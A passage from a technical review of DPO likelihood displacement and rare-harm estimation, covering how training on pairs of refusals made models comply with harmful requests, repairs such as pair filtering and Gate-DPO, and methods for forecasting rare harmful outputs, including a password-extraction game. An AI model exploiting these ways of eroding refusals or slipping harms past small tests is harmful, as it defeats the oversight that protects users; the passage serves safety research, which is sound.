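| RAD, equal weights | 92% | 38.0% | 39.8% |
| RAD, single high percentile | 88% | 39.6% | 31.8% |
| RAD, CVaR | 97% | 28.6% | 24.9% |
| RAD, weights rising exponentially | 96% | 28.0% | 19.9% |

Equal weights gave about the same results as Safe RLHF, as expected, because they make the constraint close to an average. Emphasizing the tail helped somewhat. The CVaR version had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF but a much lower cost in the tail, and the reward model rated its responses as less helpful. The HarmBench differences are small compared with the variation between training runs, which was often six percentage points or more. The same cost model supplied both the training signal and the safety scores, so harms it fails to detect would not show up in the share of safe responses.

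Chittepu and colleagues estimate the cost distribution from sampled responses, two per prompt. The worst 1% of a batch of 1,000 responses is ten responses, and a response with a probability of 0.0001 is missing from such a batch about 90% of the time. A tail constraint gives D far more weight than an average does, but only after D has been sampled and the cost model has assigned it a high cost. Until then, the estimated tail contains only the worst of the ordinary responses.

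## What moves probability to unlabeled responses, and which repair works

In several of the experiments above, DPO made the preferred responses less likely while its loss improved. Researchers disagree about the cause of this likelihood displacement, and each explanation suggests a different repair. If it happens because the loss permits too many distributions, developers need another loss, such as SquaredPO or PRO. If it happens because many preference pairs contain two nearly identical responses, developers should choose different pairs. If it happens because negative updates continue after the dispreferred response has become rare, training should weaken those updates.

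These explanations can all be partly true. Underdetermination means that the DPO loss does not penalize displacement, but it does not explain why training causes displacement. With independent logits, as in the simplest version of the four-response example, DPO always raises the probability of A. Displacement must therefore come from the weights that responses share.

### Displacement with one-word answers

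Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, looked for displacement in the simplest possible setting. They call displacement benign if the probability goes to responses about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones, such as responses with the opposite meaning.

Their prompts asked whether the model would say a given statement, and the answer was a single token. After a short round of supervised fine-tuning, they trained each model with DPO on one prompt and one pair of answers for 100 steps. They repeated this with ten different prompts and discarded runs in which the loss rose at any step. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred answer's probability during training, averaged over runs:

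| Model | Preferred over dispreferred | Probability of the preferred answer | Answers with a different meaning that rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

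These results rule out several earlier explanations. Displacement does not require long responses, many training examples or a model too small to fit the data. It also occurred without the initial supervised fine-tuning and with IPO, a loss that is minimized when the gap between the two log-ratios equals a fixed value.

The catastrophic cases vary more than the table suggests. In OLMo-1B, the probability of "Yes" rose by 0.40 on average in the first five steps, and "Yes" was among the three biggest gainers in all eight stable runs. In Llama-3-8B, "Maybe", "No" and "Never" were each among the top three in only one of five runs. The rises were also temporary. By step 25, most of the probability in OLMo-1B had moved to "no" with a space in front, a different token with the same meaning as the preferred answer. In Gemma-2B, the probability of "No" itself was 0.84 higher after 100 steps than at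 the start, so the fall in the table was temporary too. The first few steps are still the more relevant ones, because real fine-tuning usually passes over each pair only once or a few times.

### How preferring "No" to "Never" can raise "Yes"

A language model computes each token's logit as the inner product of two vectors. The hidden embedding represents the prompt and the text so far, and the unembedding represents the token and is the same in every context. A DPO step on a single-token pair moves the hidden embedding in the direction W_w − W_l, the difference between the unembeddings of the preferred and the dispreferred token. Razin and colleagues show that the log-probability of any other token z then changes in proportion to

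⟨W_z, W_w − W_l⟩

plus a term that is the same for all these tokens. The brackets denote the inner product. Subtracting W_l removes what the two answers have in common, so the remaining direction may have little to do with the meaning of the preferred answer.

Suppose each unembedding is a single number: −1 for "Yes", 1 for "No" and 2 for "Never". "No" minus "Never" is −1, so a step of size 1 lowers the hidden embedding by 1. This changes the logits by +1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never". If the probabilities were 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 before the step, they are 0.47, 0.51 and 0.02 afterwards. The step makes "No" more likely relative to "Never", which lowers the loss, but both lose probability to "Yes".

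The example leaves out the changes to the unembeddings, which raise the probability of "No" and so work against displacement. Razin and colleagues prove that if only the unembeddings change, with the hidden embedding fixed, training on a single pair of tokens never lowers the probability of the preferred one. Ren and Sutherland had analyzed the squeezing effect in this setting and suggested that it causes displacement. The proof shows that squeezing is not enough, because the upward push on the preferred token cancels it. Ren later argued that the two effects stop cancelling once long responses diverge, which may still be true but can't explain displacement with one-word answers.

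### A similarity score for preference pairs

For longer responses, the same analysis adds the hidden embeddings at every position. Razin and colleagues reduce it to one number per pair, the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES:

CHES = ⟨S_w, S_l⟩ − ‖S_w‖²

S_w is the sum of the hidden embeddings over all positions of the preferred response, and S_l is the same sum for the dispreferred response. If the two sums are equal, the CHES score is zero. If they are perpendicular, it is −‖S_w‖². If S_l is twice S_w, it is +‖S_w‖². A higher score predicts a larger fall in the preferred response's probability. The exact formula has a separate coefficient for every pair of positions, and CHES replaces them all with 1. This is a rough simplification, since only about 69% of the coefficients are positive.

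A high score corresponds to a step in which the push against B lowers A's logit more than the push for A raises it. In the four-response example, suppose such a step lowers A's logit by 0.5 and B's by 1.5 and leaves the others unchanged. The gap between the log-ratios of A and B is then 1, so with β = 1 the DPO loss falls from 0.693 to 0.313. But A's probability also falls, from 0.3 to 0.250, while C's rises to 0.688 and D's to 0.00014. If D is opposite in meaning to A and B, and the step also raises its logit by 2, D's probability reaches 0.0010, ten times its starting value.

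To test the score, Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in two common preference datasets, took 512 pairs around each of five points in the ranking, and trained a separate model on each subset. On UltraFeedback, the probability of preferred responses rose with the lowest-scoring subset and fell with the others, by more at each step up the ranking. Two simpler measures did not predict the falls. One was the number of edits between the two responses, and the other was the similarity of their last hidden embeddings alone. Because the subsets were the same size, the amount of training cannot explain the differences. This is strong evidence that the choice of pairs affects displacement even when the loss stays the same.

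The CHES score depends partly on response length. Hidden embeddings in current models nearly always have positive inner products, so a long dispreferred response tends to raise the score. Razin and colleagues therefore filter data using a version that divides by the lengths.

### How training for refusals made models comply

The most worrying result comes from an experiment meant only to make models refuse unsafe requests. Razin and colleagues used SORRY-Bench, a set of 450 such requests. For each request, Gemma-2B-IT or Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote two responses, and a judge model marked which were refusals. If only one was a refusal, it became the preferred response. Otherwise, a reward model chose. Both models already refused most requests, so more than 70% of the pairs contained two refusals.

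One pass of DPO cut the share of refusals on the training requests from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Refusals dropped similarly on held-out requests. For some requests, the models had written two refusals before training but complied afterwards. Probability had moved from the labeled refusals to unlabeled harmful answers.

The models wrote the responses themselves, but this on-policy sampling did not prevent the failure. It may have contributed to it, since two samples from a model that usually refuses tend to be alike. However, the researchers collected all the pairs before training. If they had sampled again partway through, many new pairs would have contained one refusal and one compliant answer, and DPO would have favored the refusal.

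Training only on pairs of refusals lowered the refusal rate, and so did training only on pairs of non-refusals. Picking the winner of each pair at random gave similar results, so the reward model's ranking of refusals was not the cause. Razin and colleagues don't claim that displacement is always harmful, and they note that developers have used DPO successfully for general helpfulness.

### Filtering pairs or adding a supervised term

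Razin and colleagues compared two repairs on the same pairs. The first keeps only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. The second uses all the pairs and adds a supervised term to the loss, −λ log π(y_w|x), which always pushes up the probability of the preferred response. Both prevented the drop in refusals, and filtering raised the refusal rate more.

When both responses in a pair comply with an unsafe request, the supervised term trains the model to write the preferred one, even though it is harmful too. Filtering removes most of these pairs, because pairs whose two responses are of the same type tend to have high scores. This may explain part of the difference.

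Filtering also leaves very little data. The training set had about 370 requests, so 5% is about 18 pairs. At the stated batch size of 32, one pass through those pairs is a single weight update, compared with about twelve for the full set. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked equally well, but refusals fell again when more were kept. Either the added pairs or the longer training could have caused this drop. Training on a random 5% would separate the two explanations.

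Another test used responses from various other models. Each pair had a human-labeled refusal as the preferred response and a human-labeled non-refusal as the dispreferred one. The preferred responses became more likely, and refusals did not drop. The learning rate was five times lower than in the original run, which makes the two runs harder to compare. Still, the result suggests that a clear contrast within each pair matters more here than whether the model being trained wrote the responses.

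In the SafeRLHF experiment by Xu and colleagues, the model became safer when the researchers dropped pairs of two unsafe responses, and safer still when they also dropped pairs of two safe ones. Noisy labels may explain some of this improvement, but pairs of these kinds also tend to have high CHES scores, which may be another reason dropping them helped.

### Weakening the push on rare responses

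Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, blame negative updates that continue for too long. Once a dispreferred response is very rare, they argue, pushing it down further teaches the model little and mostly squeezes other responses. Their method, Gate-DPO, multiplies the dispreferred response's log-ratio by a gate between 0 and 1:

g = σ(α(s − τ))

Here s is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the dispreferred response's tokens, τ is the level at which the gate is half closed, and α sets how abruptly it closes. With r_w and r_l for the log-ratios of the preferred and dispreferred responses, the loss is

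−log σ( β (r_w − g r_l) )

At the default settings, τ = 0.1 and α = 50, the gate is 0.99 when the average token probability is 0.2, 0.5 when it is 0.1, and 0.08 when it is 0.05. The gate never falls below 0.007. A second version sets s to the 10th percentile of the token probabilities, so that a few very unlikely tokens can close the gate. But with that version's default τ of 0.005, the gate never falls below 0.44.

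The gate also strengthens the push on the preferred response. Suppose r_w is 0, r_l is −30 and β is 0.1. In DPO, the weight on the pair has fallen to 0.047, so training hardly pushes the preferred response up. With a gate of 0.1, the weight is 0.43, about nine times as much. Mouiche and Bahi acknowledge this effect. A good result for Gate-DPO therefore doesn't prove that excessive negative updates were the problem, because the method also trains harder on the preferred response.

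The gate partly overlaps with repairs to the loss. When g is below 1, an equal fall in both log-ratios raises the gated loss. The gate therefore breaks ties in the same way as the smaller weight that Hejna and colleagues gave the dispreferred behavior. Razin and colleagues prove that such a weighting adds an upward push on the preferred response. Gate-DPO sets the weight separately for each pair and updates it during training.

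Mouiche and Bahi compared several methods on Pythia-410M, a small open model, using 5,000 pairs from Anthropic-HH. Three of the methods need a short explanation. Extended fine-tuning is Ren and Sutherland's remedy of training on both responses before DPO. DPO-Shift multiplies the dispreferred log-ratio by a factor that is the same for all pairs. Cal-DPO adds a term that pulls the preferred log-ratio towards +5 and the dispreferred one towards −5. The figures are changes in log-probability, and the margin is the gain of preferred over dispreferred responses:

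| Training | Margin | Preferred responses | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| DPO after extended fine-tuning | 8.86 | −12.20 | −20.27 |
| DPO-Shift | 14.81 | −10.60 | −25.07 |
| IPO | 8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | 7.77 | +1.03 | −3.02 |
| Gate-DPO, average token | 8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |
| Gate-DPO, rare tokens | 8.90 | +1.30 | −3.86 |
| Gated IPO, rare tokens | 7.91 | +1.22 | −2.76 |
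| Gated Cal-DPO, rare tokens | 7.22 | +1.61 | −2.06 |
| Gated DPO-Shift, rare tokens | 8.87 | +1.58 | −3.37 |

Under DPO, preferred responses became about 150,000 times less likely, and Gate-DPO reversed the fall. But Cal-DPO did nearly as well without a gate, by giving each log-ratio its own target. PRO, as Guo and colleagues implemented it, also ties each labeled response to its reference probability. The table therefore supports the view that the loss needs such an anchor at least as much as the view that negative updates last too long. DPO-Shift's failure suggests that giving the dispreferred response the same smaller weight in every pair is not enough, at least with the schedule used here.

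The exact sizes of these changes are uncertain, though their direction was the same in a separate test of the gate's settings. That test used the same model and reportedly the same amount of training, but preferred responses fell by 4.84 under DPO instead of 11.90, and rose by 3.50 under Gate-DPO instead of 1.17.

### How every measured response can fall

The last column of the table shows the average change in the log-probability of unrelated responses after training. Mouiche and Bahi measured five kinds of text that do not answer the prompt, scoring each as a response to it: responses to other prompts from the training set, responses to prompts from the test set, unrelated sentences, the preferred response with its words shuffled, and random words.

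A model should almost never give any of these responses. If a string of random words starts with a probability of e^-400 and falls by 27.55 log units, practically no probability moves. Mouiche and Bahi treat values close to zero as healthier. The column shows how much the model's distribution has sharpened, but not whether good alternative answers lost probability or harmful ones gained it.

Sharpening also explains how the probabilities of all these texts can fall even though the probabilities of all possible responses must sum to 1. Mouiche and Bahi, like Ren and Sutherland, recorded the most likely next token at each position, and the log-probability of these tokens rose by 5.85 under DPO. Suppose that the top token's probability rises from 0.80 to 0.848 at each position in a 100-token response. This adds 0.058 to the log-probability per position, or 5.8 in total. The combined probability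 of the other tokens falls from 0.20 to 0.152. If they all shrink in proportion, the log-probability of a text made up of 100 such tokens falls by 27.4. A modest shift at each position can therefore produce changes about as large as those in the experiment without making any single response common.

The preferred response can fall in the same way. If 53 of its 100 tokens are not the model's top choice, it loses 14.5 on those and gains 2.7 on the other 47, a net loss of 11.8. Whether a harmful response gains or loses probability depends on how many of its tokens are already the model's top choice in their context. None of the five groups of texts contains harmful answers to the prompt, so the experiment doesn't test a response like D.

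Displacement also varied greatly between models. On Anthropic-HH, preferred responses fell by 6.24 in Qwen1.5-7B but by only 0.06 in LLaMA-7B. Size alone can't explain the difference, since both are 7B models. Dispreferred responses fell by 10.45 in Qwen1.5-7B but by only 0.88 in LLaMA-7B, so LLaMA-7B may have learned little. On UltraFeedback, preferred responses rose by 1.13 in LLaMA-7B even without a gate. Gate-DPO made preferred responses more likely in all eight combinations of four models and two datasets.

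Some evidence suggests that the gate also improves the models' responses. GPT-4 and GPT-5.4 compared responses to 30 prompts and favored the gated version in 52.0% to 68.7% of cases, depending on the model and method. With so few prompts, many of these differences could be due to chance. The small models also often repeated themselves under both methods.

### Negative updates over a whole training run

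The squeezing effect describes a single step. Wang, Wang and colleagues, in the 2026 version of *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, asked whether negative updates keep pushing in the same direction throughout training. They let the fully trained model answer a set of held-out prompts and used these answers as endpoints. They then went back to saved versions of the model from earlier in training and calculated

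δ = ∇L_end · ∇L

where ∇L_end is the gradient of the supervised loss on the endpoints and ∇L is the gradient of the training loss. A positive δ means that a small training step would make the endpoints more likely. Gradients add up, so the researchers could score the push on preferred responses and the push against dispreferred ones separately. In a check, the scores matched the actual effect of single steps almost perfectly.

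In NPO, which trains only with negative updates, these updates moved the model towards its endpoints at every stage. In DPO, their effect depended on the prompts and the stage of training. The researchers trained Pythia-2.8B on UltraFeedback and took endpoints for two sets of prompts. On held-out UltraFeedback prompts, the push on preferred responses accounted for most of the movement, and the negative updates had no clear effect. On prompts from a different helpfulness dataset, the push on preferred responses led towards the endpoints early in training, while the negative updates led away from them. Later in training, these directions reversed. Qwen3-1.7B showed a similar reversal.

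In PPO and GRPO, which sample new responses as they train, negative updates worked against the endpoints throughout. Wang and colleagues suggest that this keeps the model exploring alternatives. The result also fits the earlier calculation that lowering the probability of a common response raises the probability of all the others, since these methods mostly sample responses the model already favors.

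One-step accounts therefore don't predict what negative updates do when combined with positive ones over a whole run. But endpoints are what the final model writes, so a push towards them isn't necessarily an improvement. Wang and colleagues generated the DPO endpoints by choosing the most likely token at each position. Squeezing makes this kind of text more probable, so it may still explain the late effect of negative updates on unfamiliar prompts.

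Two further experiments are evidence that late negative updates are useful. The researchers removed the negative updates early in DPO training, or the positive ones late, when each led away from the endpoints. Both changes lowered the win rate. They then designed a DPO variant that shifts weight from the preferred to the dispreferred response as training goes on. This is nearly the opposite of Gate-DPO, which weakens the push on a dispreferred response as it becomes less probable. The new variant beat ordinary DPO on AlpacaEval for every model they tested, including Llama3-8B.

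Both methods improved on DPO in their own tests, although they take opposite approaches. The tests differ in models, data and measures. Gate-DPO's main evidence is the log-probability of fixed texts, while Wang and colleagues counted wins for text the models wrote. A method could do well on one measure and badly on the other.

### Do unseen responses gain at random?

*3D-Properties* (Yan, Miao and colleagues, 2024) describes three stages of decline in DPO. The dispreferred response's probability drops drastically, training then does little except suppress it further, and finally the lost probability disperses to responses outside the data. To explain this, the paper compares the derivatives of the loss with respect to the two responses' probabilities. The derivative for the dispreferred response is larger by a factor of π(y_w|x)/π(y_l|x). If the preferred response has a probability of 0.3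 and the dispreferred one 0.003, the factor is 100, and it grows as the dispreferred response becomes less likely.

This imbalance is less serious than it looks because a network adjusts logits rather than probabilities, and changing a rare response's logit barely changes its probability. The two derivatives are equal in size when taken with respect to log-probabilities. An appendix to the paper reaches a similar conclusion for individual tokens, whose gradients have the same scale on both sides.

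The direct evidence for dispersal comes from a toy model with four prompts and ten responses, two of which never appeared in the preference pairs. Over 500 passes through the data, the probability of the preferred responses rose and then fell, and the two unseen responses became more likely. The effect was small when all the labeled responses started out fairly likely, as they would if the model had written them.

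The toy model has only two unseen responses, both equally unlikely at the start, so its results can't distinguish random dispersal from squeezing. Measurements on real language models favor squeezing. In experiments by Ren and Sutherland and by Mouiche and Bahi, most responses outside the data lost probability and the most likely tokens gained it. Yan and colleagues did not track unseen responses in real language models.

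They did measure labeled responses there, using the Chinese-English models Baichuan2-13B and Baichuan2-33B and problems from MATH, a set of competition questions. Each response came either from Baichuan2-33B or from another source, which was the dataset's own solutions for preferred responses and an older Qwen model for dispreferred ones. The 13-billion-parameter model used the larger model's samples too, which were about as likely under it as typical text of its own, according to the researchers. The table gives the change in log-probability per token and the share of test problems with a fully correct solution:

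| Preferred / dispreferred source | 13B: preferred | 13B: dispreferred | 13B: correct | 33B: preferred | 33B: dispreferred | 33B: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | | | 6.0% | | | 25.7% |
| Baichuan / Baichuan | −0.050 | −0.059 | 7.9% | −0.003 | −0.004 | 29.9% |
| Dataset / Baichuan | +0.051 | −0.306 | 4.8% | +0.158 | −0.073 | 29.2% |
| Baichuan / Qwen | +0.068 | −0.174 | 4.3% | +0.002 | −0.313 | 28.2% |
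| Dataset / Qwen | +0.085 | −0.116 | 3.2% | +0.057 | −0.078 | 28.6% |

Preferred responses lost probability only when both responses came from Baichuan, which is also the case where the models solved the most problems. Two solutions from one model are probably more alike than solutions from different sources, so this fits the explanation by Razin and colleagues. It also shows that a fall in the probability of preferred responses can be harmless. In the other three cases, the smaller model's preferred responses became more likely, yet it solved fewer problems than before. Raising the probability of preferred responses, as in the Gate-DPO table, is therefore not enough to show that a repair works.

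Flex-DPO, the repair that Yan and colleagues propose, gives the dispreferred response a smaller β. On the larger model it raised the share of correct solutions from 29.9% to 30.1%, a difference too small to mean much. In a test on writing Chinese poems, reducing this β improved the results at first, but they got worse below about 0.08.

### Choosing between the repairs

Of the repairs in this section, only filtering and the supervised term have evidence from harmful behavior. The other studies measured log-probabilities, correct answers or general quality. Developers who train refusals therefore have good reason to avoid pairs of two refusals or two compliant answers. They may not need CHES to find these pairs, since the judge's marks already identify them. Filtering doesn't make the loss depend on unlabeled responses, so it reduces the push towards bad distributions but doesn't rule them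 out.

No one has compared filtering, Gate-DPO, SquaredPO and PRO on the same model and data. The refusal experiment would be a good place to start, because the methods should behave differently there. Gate-DPO would probably do little at first. Its gate depends on the probability of the dispreferred response's tokens, which is high when the model generated the response itself. In tests by Yan and colleagues, this probability averaged about 0.70 for Baichuan2-33B, far above the 0.1 at which the gate is half closed. The log-probability of a 100-token refusal would have to fall by about 195 for its per-token probability to drop from 0.70 to 0.1, and most of the damage could occur long before that.

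PRO's ties would take effect much sooner, because they raise the loss as soon as both refusals fall below their reference probabilities. SquaredPO would also take effect early, but only by strengthening the effect of any gap between the two log-ratios. These predictions come from the formulas alone, and shared weights could make them wrong.

There is also little evidence from larger models. The refusal experiment used models with 2 and 8 billion parameters, and the full comparison of gated and ungated methods used one with 410 million. Of the studies in this section, only the one by Yan and colleagues used larger models, with 13 and 33 billion parameters. When both responses came from Baichuan, the probability of preferred responses fell much less in the 33-billion-parameter model than in the smaller one. But the responses were sampled from the larger model and only approximately matched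 what the smaller one would produce, so size may not be the reason.

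## Whether rare harmful outputs can grow unnoticed

The drop in refusals that Razin and colleagues measured after DPO was large enough to detect with an ordinary test. A rarer harm could grow by a much larger factor and still go unnoticed. For example, if fine-tuning raised the probability of a harmful output from one in a million to one in ten thousand, an ordinary test would probably still miss it.

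Developers would be unlikely to notice this increase from what they monitor during training. The DPO loss has no term for the output, and the increase in its probability adds only about 0.0004 nats to the KL divergence. Even at the higher rate, a group of 64 samples would have only a 0.6% chance of containing it. Developers would therefore have to rely on tests of the finished model to detect it.

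### What a clean test rules out

If an output has probability p, the chance of not seeing it in n independent samples is (1 − p)^n. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. A test with no harmful output in n samples therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 3/n.

| Samples, none of them harmful | Upper limit on the rate | Chance of this result at one in a million | At one in ten thousand |
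|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 99.9% | 90% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 99% | 37% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 97% | 5% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 5% | practically zero |

A test with 1,000 samples can rule out rates above 0.3%, which is 30 times the higher of the two rates. It would most likely find no harmful outputs either before or after fine-tuning.

Developers need more than one harmful output to show that fine-tuning has raised the rate. If the starting model and the fine-tuned model were equally harmful and sampled equally, the chance that five harmful outputs would all come from the fine-tuned model is 1 in 32. If the fine-tuned model produces one harmful output per ten thousand responses, developers need about 92,000 samples from it to have a 95% chance of collecting five. They need the same number from the starting model for comparison.

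In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) make the same point about models that are nearly perfect on benchmarks. Confirming that a model is right 99.999% of the time takes about 300,000 samples without an error, and they describe tight bounds at such rates as prohibitive to obtain. Published safety tests are often much smaller. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) cite a study that found no case of one kind of misconduct in 2,800 runs, which is consistent with a rate of up to 0.11%.

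These limits apply only to the mix of prompts in the test. If one prompt in a thousand can produce a harmful answer, and does so a tenth of the time, the average rate of harm is one in ten thousand. A test that leaves out that prompt will miss the harm, however many answers it samples for the other prompts.

Rates this low still matter after release. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, calculate that a model with a harmful-output rate of 10^-6 and a million queries a day produces one harmful output a day on average. At a billion queries a day, it would produce 1,000, or 100,000 if fine-tuning had raised the rate to 10^-4.

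### Ten thousand answers to each request

Angell and colleagues measured how often safety-trained models give harmful answers when asked the same thing repeatedly. They took 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark and used them without jailbreaks. Five open models answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling. For comparison, each model also gave one greedy answer per request, made by picking the most likely token at every step. A small judge model scored the answers from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted scores of 0.75 or more as harmful.

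| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Olmo-3-7B, that is one request compared with 56. The number of samples can also change which model looks safer. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but the order reversed after about 1,000 samples per request.

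The right-hand column is very sensitive to mistakes by the judge. If the judge wrongly marked one refusal in 10,000 as harmful, 63% of requests would appear in this column even for a model that always refused. Olmo's result suggests that the actual error rate is lower. If the judge was equally reliable for every model, its mistakes can explain at most 17.9% of requests, so most of the 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B must be real. But some of these answers are not very dangerous. One that scored 0.75 warned that producing fake passports is illegal, then described in general terms how people do it.

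The rates also depend heavily on wording. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3 reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective. Llama-3.1-8B had an estimated 1.3 × 10^-7 probability of responding harmfully when asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, but 0.28 when asked for the leading method to encourage xenophobic stances. The second wording was the most harmful of the 25 and not typical, but a test with one wording per request can miss a harm that is common under another.

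### Importance sampling

Nobody can confirm a probability of 1.3 × 10^-7 by counting, since one harmful answer would turn up in about eight million samples. Angell and colleagues obtained such figures by importance sampling, a standard technique for estimating the probability of rare events. They draw the samples from a less safe version of the model, in which harmful answers are common, and then correct for the difference:

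estimate = (1/k) Σ_i h(x_i) p(x_i)/q(x_i)

Here x_1 to x_k are answers from the less safe version, h(x_i) is 1 if the judge marks answer x_i as harmful and 0 otherwise, and p and q are the probabilities that the model of interest and the less safe version, respectively, give that answer. An answer that the less safe version gives a thousand times as often as the model of interest has a weight of 1/1000.

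In the four-response example, suppose the less safe version gives the harmful response D with probability 0.1 instead of 0.0001. About 100 of 1,000 sampled answers will then be D. Each has a weight of 0.0001/0.1, or 0.001, so the estimate is 100 × 0.001/1,000 = 0.0001, which matches the original probability. Direct sampling would need about 1.1 million samples to reach the same precision.

In the experiments, the method reduced the number of samples needed by a factor of 10 to 20, rather than 1,100. Real harmful answers take many forms with very different weights, and a few with large weights can make up most of the sum. Even so, 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities around 10^-4. Angell and colleagues checked the estimates against direct counts from 10,000 samples, excluding requests with a direct count of zero. The check therefore covers only rates of about 10^-4 and above,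 and the much smaller estimates rely on the theory.

The theory requires that the less safe version can give every harmful answer that the model can give. In practice, it must also give those answers often enough for them to appear in the sample. For example, the model might give D in two forms, one with probability 0.00009 and the other with probability 0.00001. If the less safe version almost never gave the first form, the estimate would usually be ten times too low.

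Reichherzer and colleagues ran into this problem with code-writing tasks. In one task, the less safe version's failures included none of the faulty programs that the model of interest wrote. The importance-sampling estimate was 77 times too low, and its confidence interval was far from the true rate. In another task, a single heavily weighted failure made the estimate 11 times too high.

Importance sampling also requires the model's weights, or at least its token probabilities, so outsiders cannot use it on most commercial models. Like direct counting, it depends on the judge, and any harm the judge does not recognize gets an estimated probability of zero.

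### From random inputs to forecasts

Earlier work looked at rare inputs instead of rare answers to a given input. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argued that developers cannot search the space of possible inputs thoroughly enough to be confident that a system will never behave catastrophically. It called for ways to estimate the probability of catastrophic behavior without finding an input that causes it.

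Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested methods for estimating these probabilities on very small models with one to four layers. They built random inputs token by token and estimated how often the model's top choice for the next token would be a particular rare token. They measured the actual frequencies by running about 4.3 billion inputs for each model and kind of input, and picked tokens with frequencies between 10^-9 and 10^-5. The estimation methods could use only 65,536 runs of the model, too few to see most of these tokens even once.

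One group of methods used importance sampling, with inputs chosen to favor the rare token. The other group extrapolated from the model's activations. For example, one method split the activations just before the final layer into two uncorrelated parts and treated them as independent. Pairing every first part with every second part then turned 65,536 real samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones.

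Importance sampling was more accurate than extrapolation, and both beat plain sampling. But importance sampling fails when the inputs that trigger the behavior are hard to find, which was the original reason for seeking an alternative. Extrapolation avoids the search but fails when its assumptions about the activations are wrong, for instance if the two parts are not independent. A successor, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), samples adaptively in the space of activations and warns that finding one failure is not the same as estimating how probable failures are.

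In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) have the more practical goal of using a small test to predict how likely the worst prompts in a large deployment are to produce a harmful behavior. For each test prompt, they estimate the probability p that an answer shows the behavior, even if no sampled answer did. They then convert p to a score, −log(−log p), fit a straight line through the ten highest scores, plotted against the logarithm of how rare each score is, and extend the line to make the forecast.

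A straight line in these units means that −log p shrinks by the same factor each time prompts become ten times rarer. If one prompt in 100 has a harm probability above 10^-6 and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10^-4, then −log p has shrunk by a third. Shrinking it by a third twice more gives probabilities of 0.2% for the worst prompt in 10,000 and 1.7% for the worst in 100,000. A developer who tested only 1,000 prompts and saw nothing worse than 10^-4 would have reason to expect that the worst of 100,000 prompts is more than a hundred times as likely to produce a harmful output.

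Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models with prompts asking for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast results for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, 72% were that close, and about a third were too low. Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is quick to compute but misses every other way of saying the same thing. A smaller test sampled whole answers and looked for a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted when the worst prompt's probability of producing such an answer would exceed one half.

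They also point out that a deployment can be risky even if no single prompt is likely to produce a harmful answer. If each of 100,000 prompts has a 10^-5 probability of producing one, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%.

The forecast assumes that the highest scores keep following the line beyond the test, and that the test prompts come from the same distribution as deployment prompts. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that people who want harmful answers may adapt their prompts to the model, which would break the second assumption. Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to get better estimates of p, from which they accurately predicted the worst cases among unseen prompts. However, those prompts came from the same pool of reworded requests as the test prompts, so the second assumption held by design.

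### Training a model so that its worst cases follow the forecast

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026), Schwarzer and Niekum examined what happens when the assumptions fail. They measured the probability that a model begins its answer with an offensive word when given real user prompts marked as toxic in the WildChat dataset. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In one example with Qwen3-0.6B, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

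A test set may lack a rare kind of prompt that appears in deployment. If those prompts have little in common with the ones in the test set, no formula can recover their risk from the test set. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore change the model instead of the formula. In each training step, they randomly split a large set of prompts into a small test set and a large deployment set, make the forecast from the first, and use its error on the second as the training loss.

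A model could reduce this error by becoming more dangerous, because raising the low scores also straightens the line. In a run that did nothing to prevent this, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, while the highest probability of a harmful answer rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The standard version of the method therefore leaves out the part of each update that would raise a prompt's risk.

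The main language-model experiment was a game in which the system prompt contains a password and forbids the model to reveal it. Prompts optimized to extract the password made up 0.32% of the total. A test set of 44 prompts had an 87% chance of containing none of them, while a deployment set of 891 had a 94% chance of containing at least one. The training method reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, compared with less than 6 for simply training the model not to leak the password. On the toxic prompts, a version of the method that changes the model as little as possible reduced the error by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 held-out sets of prompts.

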